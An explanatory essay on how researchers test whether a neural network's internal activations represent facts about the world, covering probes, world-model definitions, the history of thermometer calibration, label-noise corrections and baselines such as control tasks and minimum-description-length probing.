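# Checking an AI System's Internal Representations Against the World

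## What is checked, and why reality cannot be consulted directly

Checking an AI system's internal representations means finding out whether the numbers inside the system stand for things outside it, and do so correctly. These systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on examples until the program does its task well. Because nobody writes the finished program by hand, its workings aren't known in advance. Researchers have looked at whether a network trained on the move lists of a board game contains something like a board, and whether one trained on text contains something that differs between true and false sentences. Their methods come partly from computer science, and the worries about those methods go back to older work on measurement and on what it takes for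 one thing to stand for another.

### Activations and layers

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer uses the weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The numbers computed at one layer for one input are the network's activations at that layer, and together they make up its internal state. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so activations are the place to look for anything that should change when the world does.

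Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses f_l(x) for what a network f computes at layer l when the input is x. The layer matters because a fact may be easy to find at one layer and absent at another. A modest transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) might have twelve layers and compute 768 numbers at each layer for every item of its input. An input of three items would then produce 27,648 activations, none of them labeled.

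### A walker on a line of five positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer of that size and four other kinds of network on a simple world. A walker starts at position 1 on a line with positions 1 to 5. R moves the walker up one position, L moves it down one, and a third move leaves it in place. L is illegal at 1 and R is illegal at 5. A program generates a list of a hundred moves, choosing each at random from the legal ones. The network receives only this list and is trained to predict the next move.

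Given the sequence R R L, the walker goes from 1 to 2, then to 3, then back to 2. The world state, meaning the condition of the thing modelled at a given moment, is now "position 2", though the numeral 2 appears nowhere in the input. Any legal sequence with one more R than L, such as a single R, also ends at 2, because the position always equals 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. If a network has modelled the line, its activations for all these sequences should share something that is missing from its activations for R R, which ends at 3.

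With five positions, the top prediction of every network that Vafa and colleagues trained was always a legal move. That is complete success at the training task, but it doesn't settle whether the networks represent the position. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a network can get the legal moves right at the end of a sequence even if its final activations don't distinguish between these positions.

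### When a state represents something

What would it take for some of those 768 numbers to represent position 2? One long-standing answer is that they must carry information about it, in the sense in which, to use the examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of this, mutual information:

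I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise on learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be at any of the five positions, so H(X) is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If the internal state Y separates only "left end", "right end" and "somewhere between", it leaves three positions open in three cases out of five, so H(X | Y) is (3/5) log₂ 3, or about 0.95 bits. The state therefore carries about 1.37 of the 2.32 bits of information about the position.

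Representing something must take more than carrying information about it, however. The measure is symmetrical, so the walker's position carries exactly as much information about the activations as they carry about the position, yet nobody would conclude that the walker represents the network. Also, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so if representing were only carrying information, nothing could ever misrepresent.

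Yetman adds three conditions, illustrated with a map of Toronto. The system must be able to exploit the information, as a person does when navigating by the map but not when mopping up milk with it. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances. And the state must help cause that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory where it was printed, but nothing its owner does depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent ink for the owner. Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary.

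He proposes them because machine-learning papers apply the word "representation" to almost anything a network computes between input and output. In the stricter sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for it.

Harding, whose 2023 account Yetman discusses, thinks such a state must also be capable of being wrong, partly because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. Yetman drops this requirement. He argues that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, since a driver who reads a good map upside down will fail reliably, and a driver who keeps to the highways will succeed with a map that has only the highways right. He may well be right about what makes something a representation, but Harding's condition is hard to do without when checking one, because a state that could not be wrong would pass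 every test.

"World model" is looser still. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, note that the term has no universally accepted definition, and take it to mean internal representations that track objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. On the line, that would include both the walker's position and the fact that R adds one to it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask for less, only that the network represent the current state, but they spell out the requirement exactly. Start with a walk w. An observation function α turns it into a list of moves, the first layers f₁ turn the list into activations, and a reading g turns the activations into a position. A modelling function φ goes straight from the walk to the position. The network contains a world model if the two routes agree:

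g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For R R L the right-hand side is 2, so the reading must also give 2, at least to a good approximation, and likewise for other walks. The reading must be simple (usually linear), since an elaborate one could compute the value itself. The definition doesn't depend on how well the system performs. A table of every possible tic-tac-toe game would predict the board perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying it has a model of the game.

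### Four questions

"Does the network represent the position?" turns out to bundle together several things that can have different answers:

1. Is the information present in the activations?
2. Does the network use it?
3. Does the match hold in new cases?
4. Is the state about the world, or only about the text?

Presence is the easiest of these to show and probably the easiest to overrate. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple reading cannot extract the same thing from the raw input. The five-position line fails this condition when the readings are linear, because the position is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a linear formula over the list of moves. So we would learn rather little about what the network had done by finding the position in its activations with a linear reading. Li and colleagues raise the same doubt about the geography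 that other researchers have read out of language models, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of it.

A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. Li and colleagues imagine activations in two parts, where one part contains the world model and the later layers read only the other. Changing the state and watching the output tests whether the network uses the information. Overwriting "2" with "1" after R R L should stop a network that uses the position from predicting L. Overwriting "2" with "3" leaves the legal moves the same, so an unchanged output would not show whether the network uses the position.

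The check needs new cases because an internal state tracks a fact only if it changes with that fact, including in cases that weren't used to find the match. A reading that works on lists of a hundred moves may fail on longer ones, or the network may not use the position when its task changes, for instance to reporting whether the walker is on the left half of the line. Li and colleagues use the term "local world model" for a world model that operates only over some states of the world, and they speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

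Li and colleagues complain that research of this kind doesn't always distinguish the world from the data, and the line example shows how easy they are to confuse. The number of Rs minus the number of Ls is a fact about a string of symbols, while the position is a fact about a walker. On every legal list the two differ by exactly 1, so an internal state that matches one matches the other, and no experiment on accurate lists could show which of them the state represents. The difference would vary if the program sometimes left out a move. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the text or the world, and his four conditions don't require an answer, since the thing represented may be a feature of either the input or the environment.

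### One thermometer against another

To answer any of the four questions, a researcher compares the activations with a standard, which may be a simulator's record, a measurement, or a human label. The standard is itself a representation. The researcher cannot compare the activations directly with the walker's position, only with a variable in a program whose value is 2.

This causes no problem on the line. The walker exists only in the program, so the record can hardly be wrong about where it is. A bug would change the walk itself or the copy of the record. In this sense the world state is known exactly, and Vafa and colleagues chose their test worlds for this reason.

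Outside a simulator, researchers can't look up the true state of the world to check a representation against it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews character by character, and found a single unit whose activation predicted very well whether a review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues describe that unit as a model of the writer's state of mind, but it is checked against a labeller's reading of the review. If a sarcastic review fooled the labeller but not the network, the comparison would count this as the network's mistake. Using scientific theories as the standard doesn't avoid the problem either. Gupta and Pruthi point out that what people call their models of the real world are more precisely models of their theories about it, and some of those theories, such as Bohr's picture of electrons on fixed orbits, are no longer accepted.

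Physicists faced this difficulty long ago with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives readings from mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. We can't check which is right against the temperature itself, because we observe only the height of a column of liquid. Inferring the temperature X from the height Y requires a law, X = f(Y), and testing that law would require already knowing X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

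Internal states pose the same problem. The activations are Y, the fact of interest is X, and f is the translation function that pairs internal states with world states. In the line example, the simulator provides X for every sequence, so researchers can work out f on some sequences and test it on others. This wasn't possible for temperature, because nobody had a list of true values.

In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers for consistency rather than accuracy, reasoning that thermometers of one type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one sort of glass read 360.5 and in another 354. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 of a degree of each other up to 340. This made air the better instrument but did not prove it accurate,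 because in principle several types could each pass the test and still contradict one another.

Needing a second instrument to check the first does not make the check circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Franklin and his colleagues, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as they get hotter. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, so the test seems to assume its own result. Franklin and his colleagues answer this by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer that doesn't rely on thermal expansion. The gas thermometer has errors of its own, but they needn't be the same errors. Such a standard is independent of the instrument being tested, though not of all representation, and philosophers disagree about whether a check needs more than that.

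This problem becomes pressing when AI systems answer questions that people cannot check. With no label to compare the answer against, the internal state may be among the few other things left to examine. A good record on checkable questions is less reassuring than it seems. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were close to perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The researchers could recognize the error because they already knew Newton's law.

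## Choosing what to check against

Few facts can be checked against a standard as good as the simulator that produced those planetary orbits. Outside a simulator, a researcher has to choose between instrument readings, curated facts, human judgements and the network's own other answers, and each goes wrong in a different way.

### Five kinds of standard

The record of a simulated world is complete and exact. The experimenter can look up any variable at any step, generate as many new cases as needed, and rerun the same world with one thing changed. But such worlds are small and simplified. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny next to the sun's, so their record is exact for the simulated orbits but only approximate for any real solar system. Simulations also move planets in small time steps, and the resulting errors add up. The experimenter can detect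 these errors by checking whether halving the time step changes the result, or whether a quantity that should stay constant, such as a planet's energy, drifts over a long run. Errors from simplification can be found only by comparing the simulation with real observations.

Even when researchers have an exact record to check against, they can disagree about what a network has learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues replicated the orbit experiment and came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that training a network further, as Vafa and colleagues did, damages what is being tested. They instead used linear probes, small models that learn to predict a fact from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Their probes recovered the inverse-square form of gravity, with correlations above 0.90 on simulations unlike the training ones,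 while tests that altered the network could give correlations of about 0.05.

Instrument readings cover facts that no simulator contains. Specialists in measurement distinguish an instrument's indication, say the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, such as a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with 68% probability. Inferring the outcome from the indication takes assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a measuring rod that expands when warm, which is corrected for with an equation whose constants have errors of their own. Random errors show up as scatter across repeated measurements, but a systematic error stays the same each time, so exposing it takes a different kind of instrument. Scientists also routinely estimate past air temperatures for regions without thermometers by using models to process readings from elsewhere,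 so checking a network against those estimates means checking one model against another.

Curated facts, such as a table of city coordinates or a list of true and false sentences, are easy to get and cover many cases. Some entries will be wrong or go out of date. A table from 2020 gives the capital of Kazakhstan as Nur-Sultan, which has since been renamed Astana, so a network with the current name would be marked wrong. Spot checks against a second source find errors like this, but they don't reveal what the compilers left out, which tends to be obscure cities and sentences that are hard to judge true or false. Only new cases from outside the list can show whether those omissions matter.

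For some facts, such as whether a caller has finished speaking, human judgement is almost the only standard. Its error rate depends heavily on how researchers collect and combine the answers, so a single error rate for human labels in general means very little. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists two sets of human labels for the same collection of small photographs, one with 9.01% of the labels wrong and the other with 40.21%. Comparing labellers exposes the mistakes they don't share, but not a misconception that most people hold.

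Labels written by a language model have a similar weakness when the same source supplies both the training and the test labels, and a researcher needs a second labeller to find out how much the choice of labeller matters. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used one source for both and added an independent labeller as a check. On one set of 224 items, the independent labeller agreed with the test labels 97.3% of the time, and the model under test scored 90.2% against one set of labels and 89.6% against the other, so the choice of labeller hardly mattered there.

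When no better standard is available, researchers can check a network's answers against each other. If an internal state represents "this sentence is true", it should reverse when the sentence is negated and stay the same when the sentence is paraphrased. This test needs no labels, so it works even on questions nobody can answer. But a network that is consistently wrong will also pass, so detecting consistent errors requires at least a few questions whose answers someone has established in another way.

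### The standard's vocabulary

The choice of standard also fixes how the facts are described, which can decide the result. For example, the activations might contain the walker's position on the five-position line as a single number from 1 to 5. A linear probe for position would then succeed perfectly. The walker's distance from the nearest end and the half of the line it is on give the same information, since together they fix the position. But from position 1 to position 5 the distance goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. If the five positions are equally common, the best linear prediction of distance from position is 0.8 everywhere, which explains none of the variation. A linear probe for distance would therefore fail completely, even though distance is part of an equivalent description. Similarly, probe results for a network trained on the board game Othello depended on whether the record listed discs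 by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

Researchers can avoid choosing between equivalent descriptions by testing only whether the network treats two inputs as the same state, as Vafa and colleagues do. Equivalent descriptions agree on which inputs those are, so they all give the same result. Researchers still have to decide what counts as the same state. If the record had only "left end", "right end" and "between", a network that merged positions 2, 3 and 4 would pass.

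Numbers can also have relations that the things they measure don't. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, notes that 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60°C isn't twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Some scales, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, give only an order, and star ratings probably do too. Fitting a linear probe to star ratings treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, so a poor fit may be due more to the ratings than to the network.

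### Building a standard where none exists

There may be no record, instrument or trusted labeller to start from, as was the case when thermometry began. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested which liquid expands evenly with temperature. He mixed freezing and boiling water in known proportions and calculated the expected temperature of each mixture. On his scale of 0 to 80, equal amounts should have given 40. According to NYU's notes on Chang's book, his thermometers read 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water for that mixture. De Luc took this as strong evidence for mercury.

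De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure how much heat water takes per degree, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

This is again the problem of nomic measurement, which philosophers also call the coordination problem. It arises for any quantity whose theory and measurements depend on each other for support. Tal describes several attempts to avoid it by definition. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses would strictly be two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Ernst Mach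 held that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until people choose a standard fluid.

Someone checking a network could likewise define "positive review" as whatever the labellers call positive. The labels would then be right by definition, and an internal state that matched a review's actual sentiment would count as wrong wherever the labellers had made a mistake. Realists about measurement object that such definitions make it hard to explain what scientists mean by accuracy and error, or why they work to make measurements more accurate. This objection seems right for most of the facts one would want to find in a network, but less obviously so for "positive review".

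In the 1840s, Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agree among themselves. He needed almost no theory of heat for this, but he had to assume that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can justify it. Regnault also used mercury thermometers, which his own results had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. This was tolerable because the tubes held so little air that an error there barely changed the final reading.

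Regnault also compared air with other gases, and not all of them were interchangeable with it. An early twentieth-century handbook, *High Temperatures*, reports that his hydrogen and carbonic acid thermometers agreed with the air thermometer to about 0.2 of a degree, which he considered within his margin of error, but his sulphurous acid thermometer read 317.7 degrees when the air thermometer read 320.7.

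Chang says the science got past this point through a process he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then use the findings to improve it. NYU's notes describe one of his examples, a problem Fahrenheit had in measuring the temperature of a mixture. The vessel has its own temperature, which distorts the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, but that is what we are trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading, and repeating.

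For example, suppose the mixture alone would settle at 60 degrees and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the final temperature is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. Starting the vessel at 59 gives 59.9, and starting it at 59.9 gives 59.99. Each round shrinks the error tenfold, even though nobody knew the answer beforehand. The procedure removes the error due to the vessel but not any error in the thermometer.

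Other corrections to thermometers came from comparing instruments that work on different principles. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which turns heat into a voltage) and alcohol thermometers, and found that they converged on about −40°C. Later, finer measurements by Pierre Chappuis showed that even hydrogen and nitrogen thermometers differ systematically, by about a hundredth of a degree, between 0 and 100 degrees. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures chose hydrogen as its standard. Joule and Thomson had established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with a scale that Thomson derived from the theory of heat engines, so Regnault's choice turned out to be a good one, for a reason he didn't have when he made it.

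Chang doesn't claim that this process must end in the truth. He thinks we can't use truth to measure progress and should judge a standard by recognized virtues such as consistency and scope. Tal doubts that the method carries over to things like well-being, where ethical considerations affect what a questionnaire should measure. I expect the same problem with an internal state that supposedly stands for "harmful" or "fair", where more rounds of labelling may only make the labellers agree more.

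### What label error does to a score

Suppose a fact has two possible values, the labels are wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent of the state. Let p be the true accuracy of the state. The state matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured score is

m = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 5%), a perfect state scores 95% and a state that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. One at chance scores 50% with or without label errors. A state's true accuracy is p = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), where m is its measured accuracy, so a score of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same idea for facts with k possible values, assuming that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1. A perfect state still scores 1 − e. Instrument error similarly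 limits the score when the state is checked against measurements. If real temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the instrument adds random error with a standard deviation of 3, a perfect state can explain at most 100/109 of the variance in the readings, or about 92%.

Studies cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) suggest that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

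Independent errors lower scores without changing which of two states scores higher on average, since m rises with p as long as e is below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason why learning from randomly corrupted labels works. Errors that the state shares with the labels are more serious because they can change which state scores higher. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a state that reproduced every one of the labellers' mistakes would score 100%, while a perfect state would score 95%.

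A score above the cap is therefore a warning. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, calculates such a cap from a sample of 197 clips. Labels were 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of the test set where two recorded sources of evidence agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the rest. The weighted average gives a cap of 97.1%, well above the best model's score of 86.13%. On three clips, seven labellers all contradicted the listener who scored the sample, and listening again showed that the labellers were right.

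This is Chang's kind of correction on a small scale, and it can inflate the score if researchers recheck only the cases where the label and the state disagree. In the 86% example, they would fix the labels in the 4.5% of all cases where the label was wrong and the state right, but miss the 0.5% where both were wrong. The score would rise to 90.5%, slightly above the true 90%.

### Writing the test down

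All of this is easiest to handle if the researcher commits to four things before looking at any activations. Here they are for a test of whether a state stands for a review being positive:

1. **The fact, in the vocabulary of the test.** The reviewer recommends the product, yes or no.
2. **The standard.** The majority verdict of three readers who never see the network's output.
3. **Its error rate, and how anyone knows it.** A more careful reader rechecks 200 reviews, picked at random, and finds 10 wrong labels. That is 5%, give or take about 3 points.
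4. **The cases held back.** A thousand reviews that play no part in fitting the probe, including some from product categories that the probe has never met.

Holding back whole categories is a harder test than holding back random reviews, because random reviews resemble those used for fitting. Internò and colleagues run an equivalent test on orbits, using simulations whose star masses or starting speeds lie outside the range of the training data.

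If the state then scores 86% on the held-back reviews, its true accuracy would be about 87.5% with 2% of the labels wrong, 90% with 5% wrong, and 93% with 8% wrong. Rechecking more labels would narrow that range, but testing on more reviews would not.

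## Reading a fact out of a network's activations

Once researchers have chosen the fact, the standard and the held-back cases, they usually look for the fact by training a probe on the network's activations. Probing takes little compute and often gives high scores, but it is hard to work out what the same probe would have scored if the activations did not encode the fact.

### Training a probe

Training a probe takes four steps.

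1. Run each input through the network and save the activations. With n inputs and d activations for each, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. The standard supplies a matching table Y of true values.
2. Choose where to read. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for every token at every layer. For a name, researchers usually read the last token, because a network that works from left to right has the whole name only at that point. They often fit a probe at every layer. The best layer should be chosen on cases outside the final test, since the highest of many scores is partly luck.
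3. Fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its predictions are Ŷ = AW. A common method, ridge regression, picks the weights W that minimize ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the squared error and the second penalizes large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The exact solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. If the fact is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.
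4. Test the probe on held-out cases, preferably of a different kind from those used for fitting.

For the walker on the line, the row of A for R R L would hold the 768 activations at the final L, and the entry in Y would be 2.

For numerical facts, the usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is a true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

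### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this procedure to look for locations and dates in the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. For locations, they collected names of places across the world, the United States and New York City, with their coordinates. For dates, they used historical figures with their year of death, songs, films and books with their release date, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication date. Each of the six datasets had about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. They ran each entry through the network, saved the activations at the last token and fitted ridge probes at every layer.

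The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, and larger models did better. The table gives results from 60% of the way through the layers for the smallest model (7 billion weights) and the largest (70 billion).

| Dataset | R², 7B, linear | R², 70B, linear | R², 70B, nonlinear | Error, 70B, block included | Error, 70B, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
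| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 hidden units, scored only slightly higher than the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the network encodes space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name barely changed the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

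The last two columns address the researchers' own worry that a probe could get its geography from the labels rather than the activations. If the activations contained only a yes-or-no signal for each country, a probe could weight each signal by that country's average latitude, which would put every place at the center of its country and score well on a world map. So they refitted the probes with a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out, and tested them on the missing block. For each entry, the error is the fraction of entries whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5.

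The probes did worse on countries left out of their training data, though much better than chance. They tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into ours. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no signals that ignored national borders could produce the same pattern. The error was close to chance for New York's boroughs.

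Some later work has extended the finding. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes identified spatial relations almost perfectly in a Llama-3.2 model, and that nonlinear probes again did no better. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used nonlinear probes on models tuned to locate places from descriptions, and recovered coordinates most precisely from the later layers.

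A place's name gives hints about its location, so part of a probe's score could be achieved without the network. A town whose name ends in "-grad", for example, is unlikely to be in Brazil. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for world and US places, and that the probes still recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained. For example, if a probe scores 0.88 and spelling alone scores 0.5, the probe explains 0.38 of the remaining 0.5, or 76%. The Llama-2 result therefore holds up after this correction, though much less than the full 0.88 is due to the network.

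A harder baseline uses static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only a few hundred cities and small models, but they didn't try static embeddings on their own data. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran several published analyses with static embeddings in place of activations. The embeddings passed the controls, such as keyword baselines, that the original studies had used to rule out word associations as the explanation, so those controls do not rule it out. Where language models did better, the study distinguished sorting places into countries from ordering them correctly within a country, because a map requires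 both.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why word statistics contain a map. It starts from the observation that how often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that, in word-embedding models, this pattern arranges the representations of places so that linear probes can easily read their coordinates, and it finds the predicted arrangement in larger models too. If the theory is right, we should expect any system that learns well which words occur together to contain a linear map of the world.

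### How a high score can be empty

A linear probe on 768 activations has 769 adjustable numbers, one weight for each activation plus a constant. It can therefore fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 points in general position, even if the labels were assigned by coin flips. For 769 points, general position means that they don't all lie on one flat surface of 767 dimensions. Similarly, a straight line in a plane can separate three points into two groups in every possible way unless the points are in a row.

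Beyond that limit the probe fails on some labellings, but only gradually. For N points in general position, the number of labellings that a linear probe on d activations can fit is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and a line can produce 14 of them. When N is 2(d + 1), the sum covers exactly half of all the binomial terms, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. With 768 activations this happens at 1,538 points. The largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 activations per token, so a probe on it could fit random labels for 8,193 names perfectly.

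Held-out cases expose this sort of fit when they share nothing with the cases used for fitting, because memorizing random labels for old names does not help with new ones. In text, however, the same words usually appear in both the training and test sentences, so a probe that has memorized a label for each word will score well on both without finding anything more general.

The five-position line shows a different problem. The position is a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe given only the counts of Rs and Ls gets R² = 1 on held-out lists of any length. A probe on a network's activations that scored 0.99 would look impressive but would do slightly worse than this baseline.

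The test would be more informative if L at position 1 were legal and left the walker where it was. The sequence L R would then end at 2 and R L at 1, although both contain one R and one L. A probe on the counts would have to give the same answer for both, so a probe that got both right from a network's activations would be using information that the counts don't contain.

### Random labels and other baselines

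Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a task that can be solved only by memorizing to test how much a probe can do that way. The real task was to label each word in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

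They ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the nonlinear one could have got most of its score by recognizing words and remembering their labels.

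Limiting the probe helps, though not every limit works. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular limit at the time, did not reliably help. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after tuning, so using only linear probes would have missed some of what could be predicted.

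Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy comes from making the word itself easier to identify, rather than from representing parts of speech better. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who proposed linear probes for image networks in 2016, compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Hewitt and Liang instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

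*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomized network. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so subtracting it removes more than the probe's contribution. *Probing Classifiers* also points out that it is unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, because sentences don't recur the way words do.

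One answer is to design the randomization around whatever shortcut is available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states go with success on a task. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing scores 0.5. The real probes beat their shuffled counterparts in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

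Two more baselines keep the real labels and replace the activations. The first uses the raw input or a simple summary of it, such as move counts, spelling or static embeddings. The second uses activations from a network with the same design and random weights. Random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information, so this baseline can be surprisingly high. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988 from a trained model, and 0.534 and 0.474 from an untrained copy. Training therefore accounts for about half of the trained model's score.

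### Measuring effort in bits

Accuracy measures how well a probe does in the end, but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels. In their setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

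The receiver needs the probe as well, and in the simpler of their two methods nobody has to send it. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both people then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next 0.1%. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. For n labels of K possible kinds, sent in S blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total is

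L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i+1 | its activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

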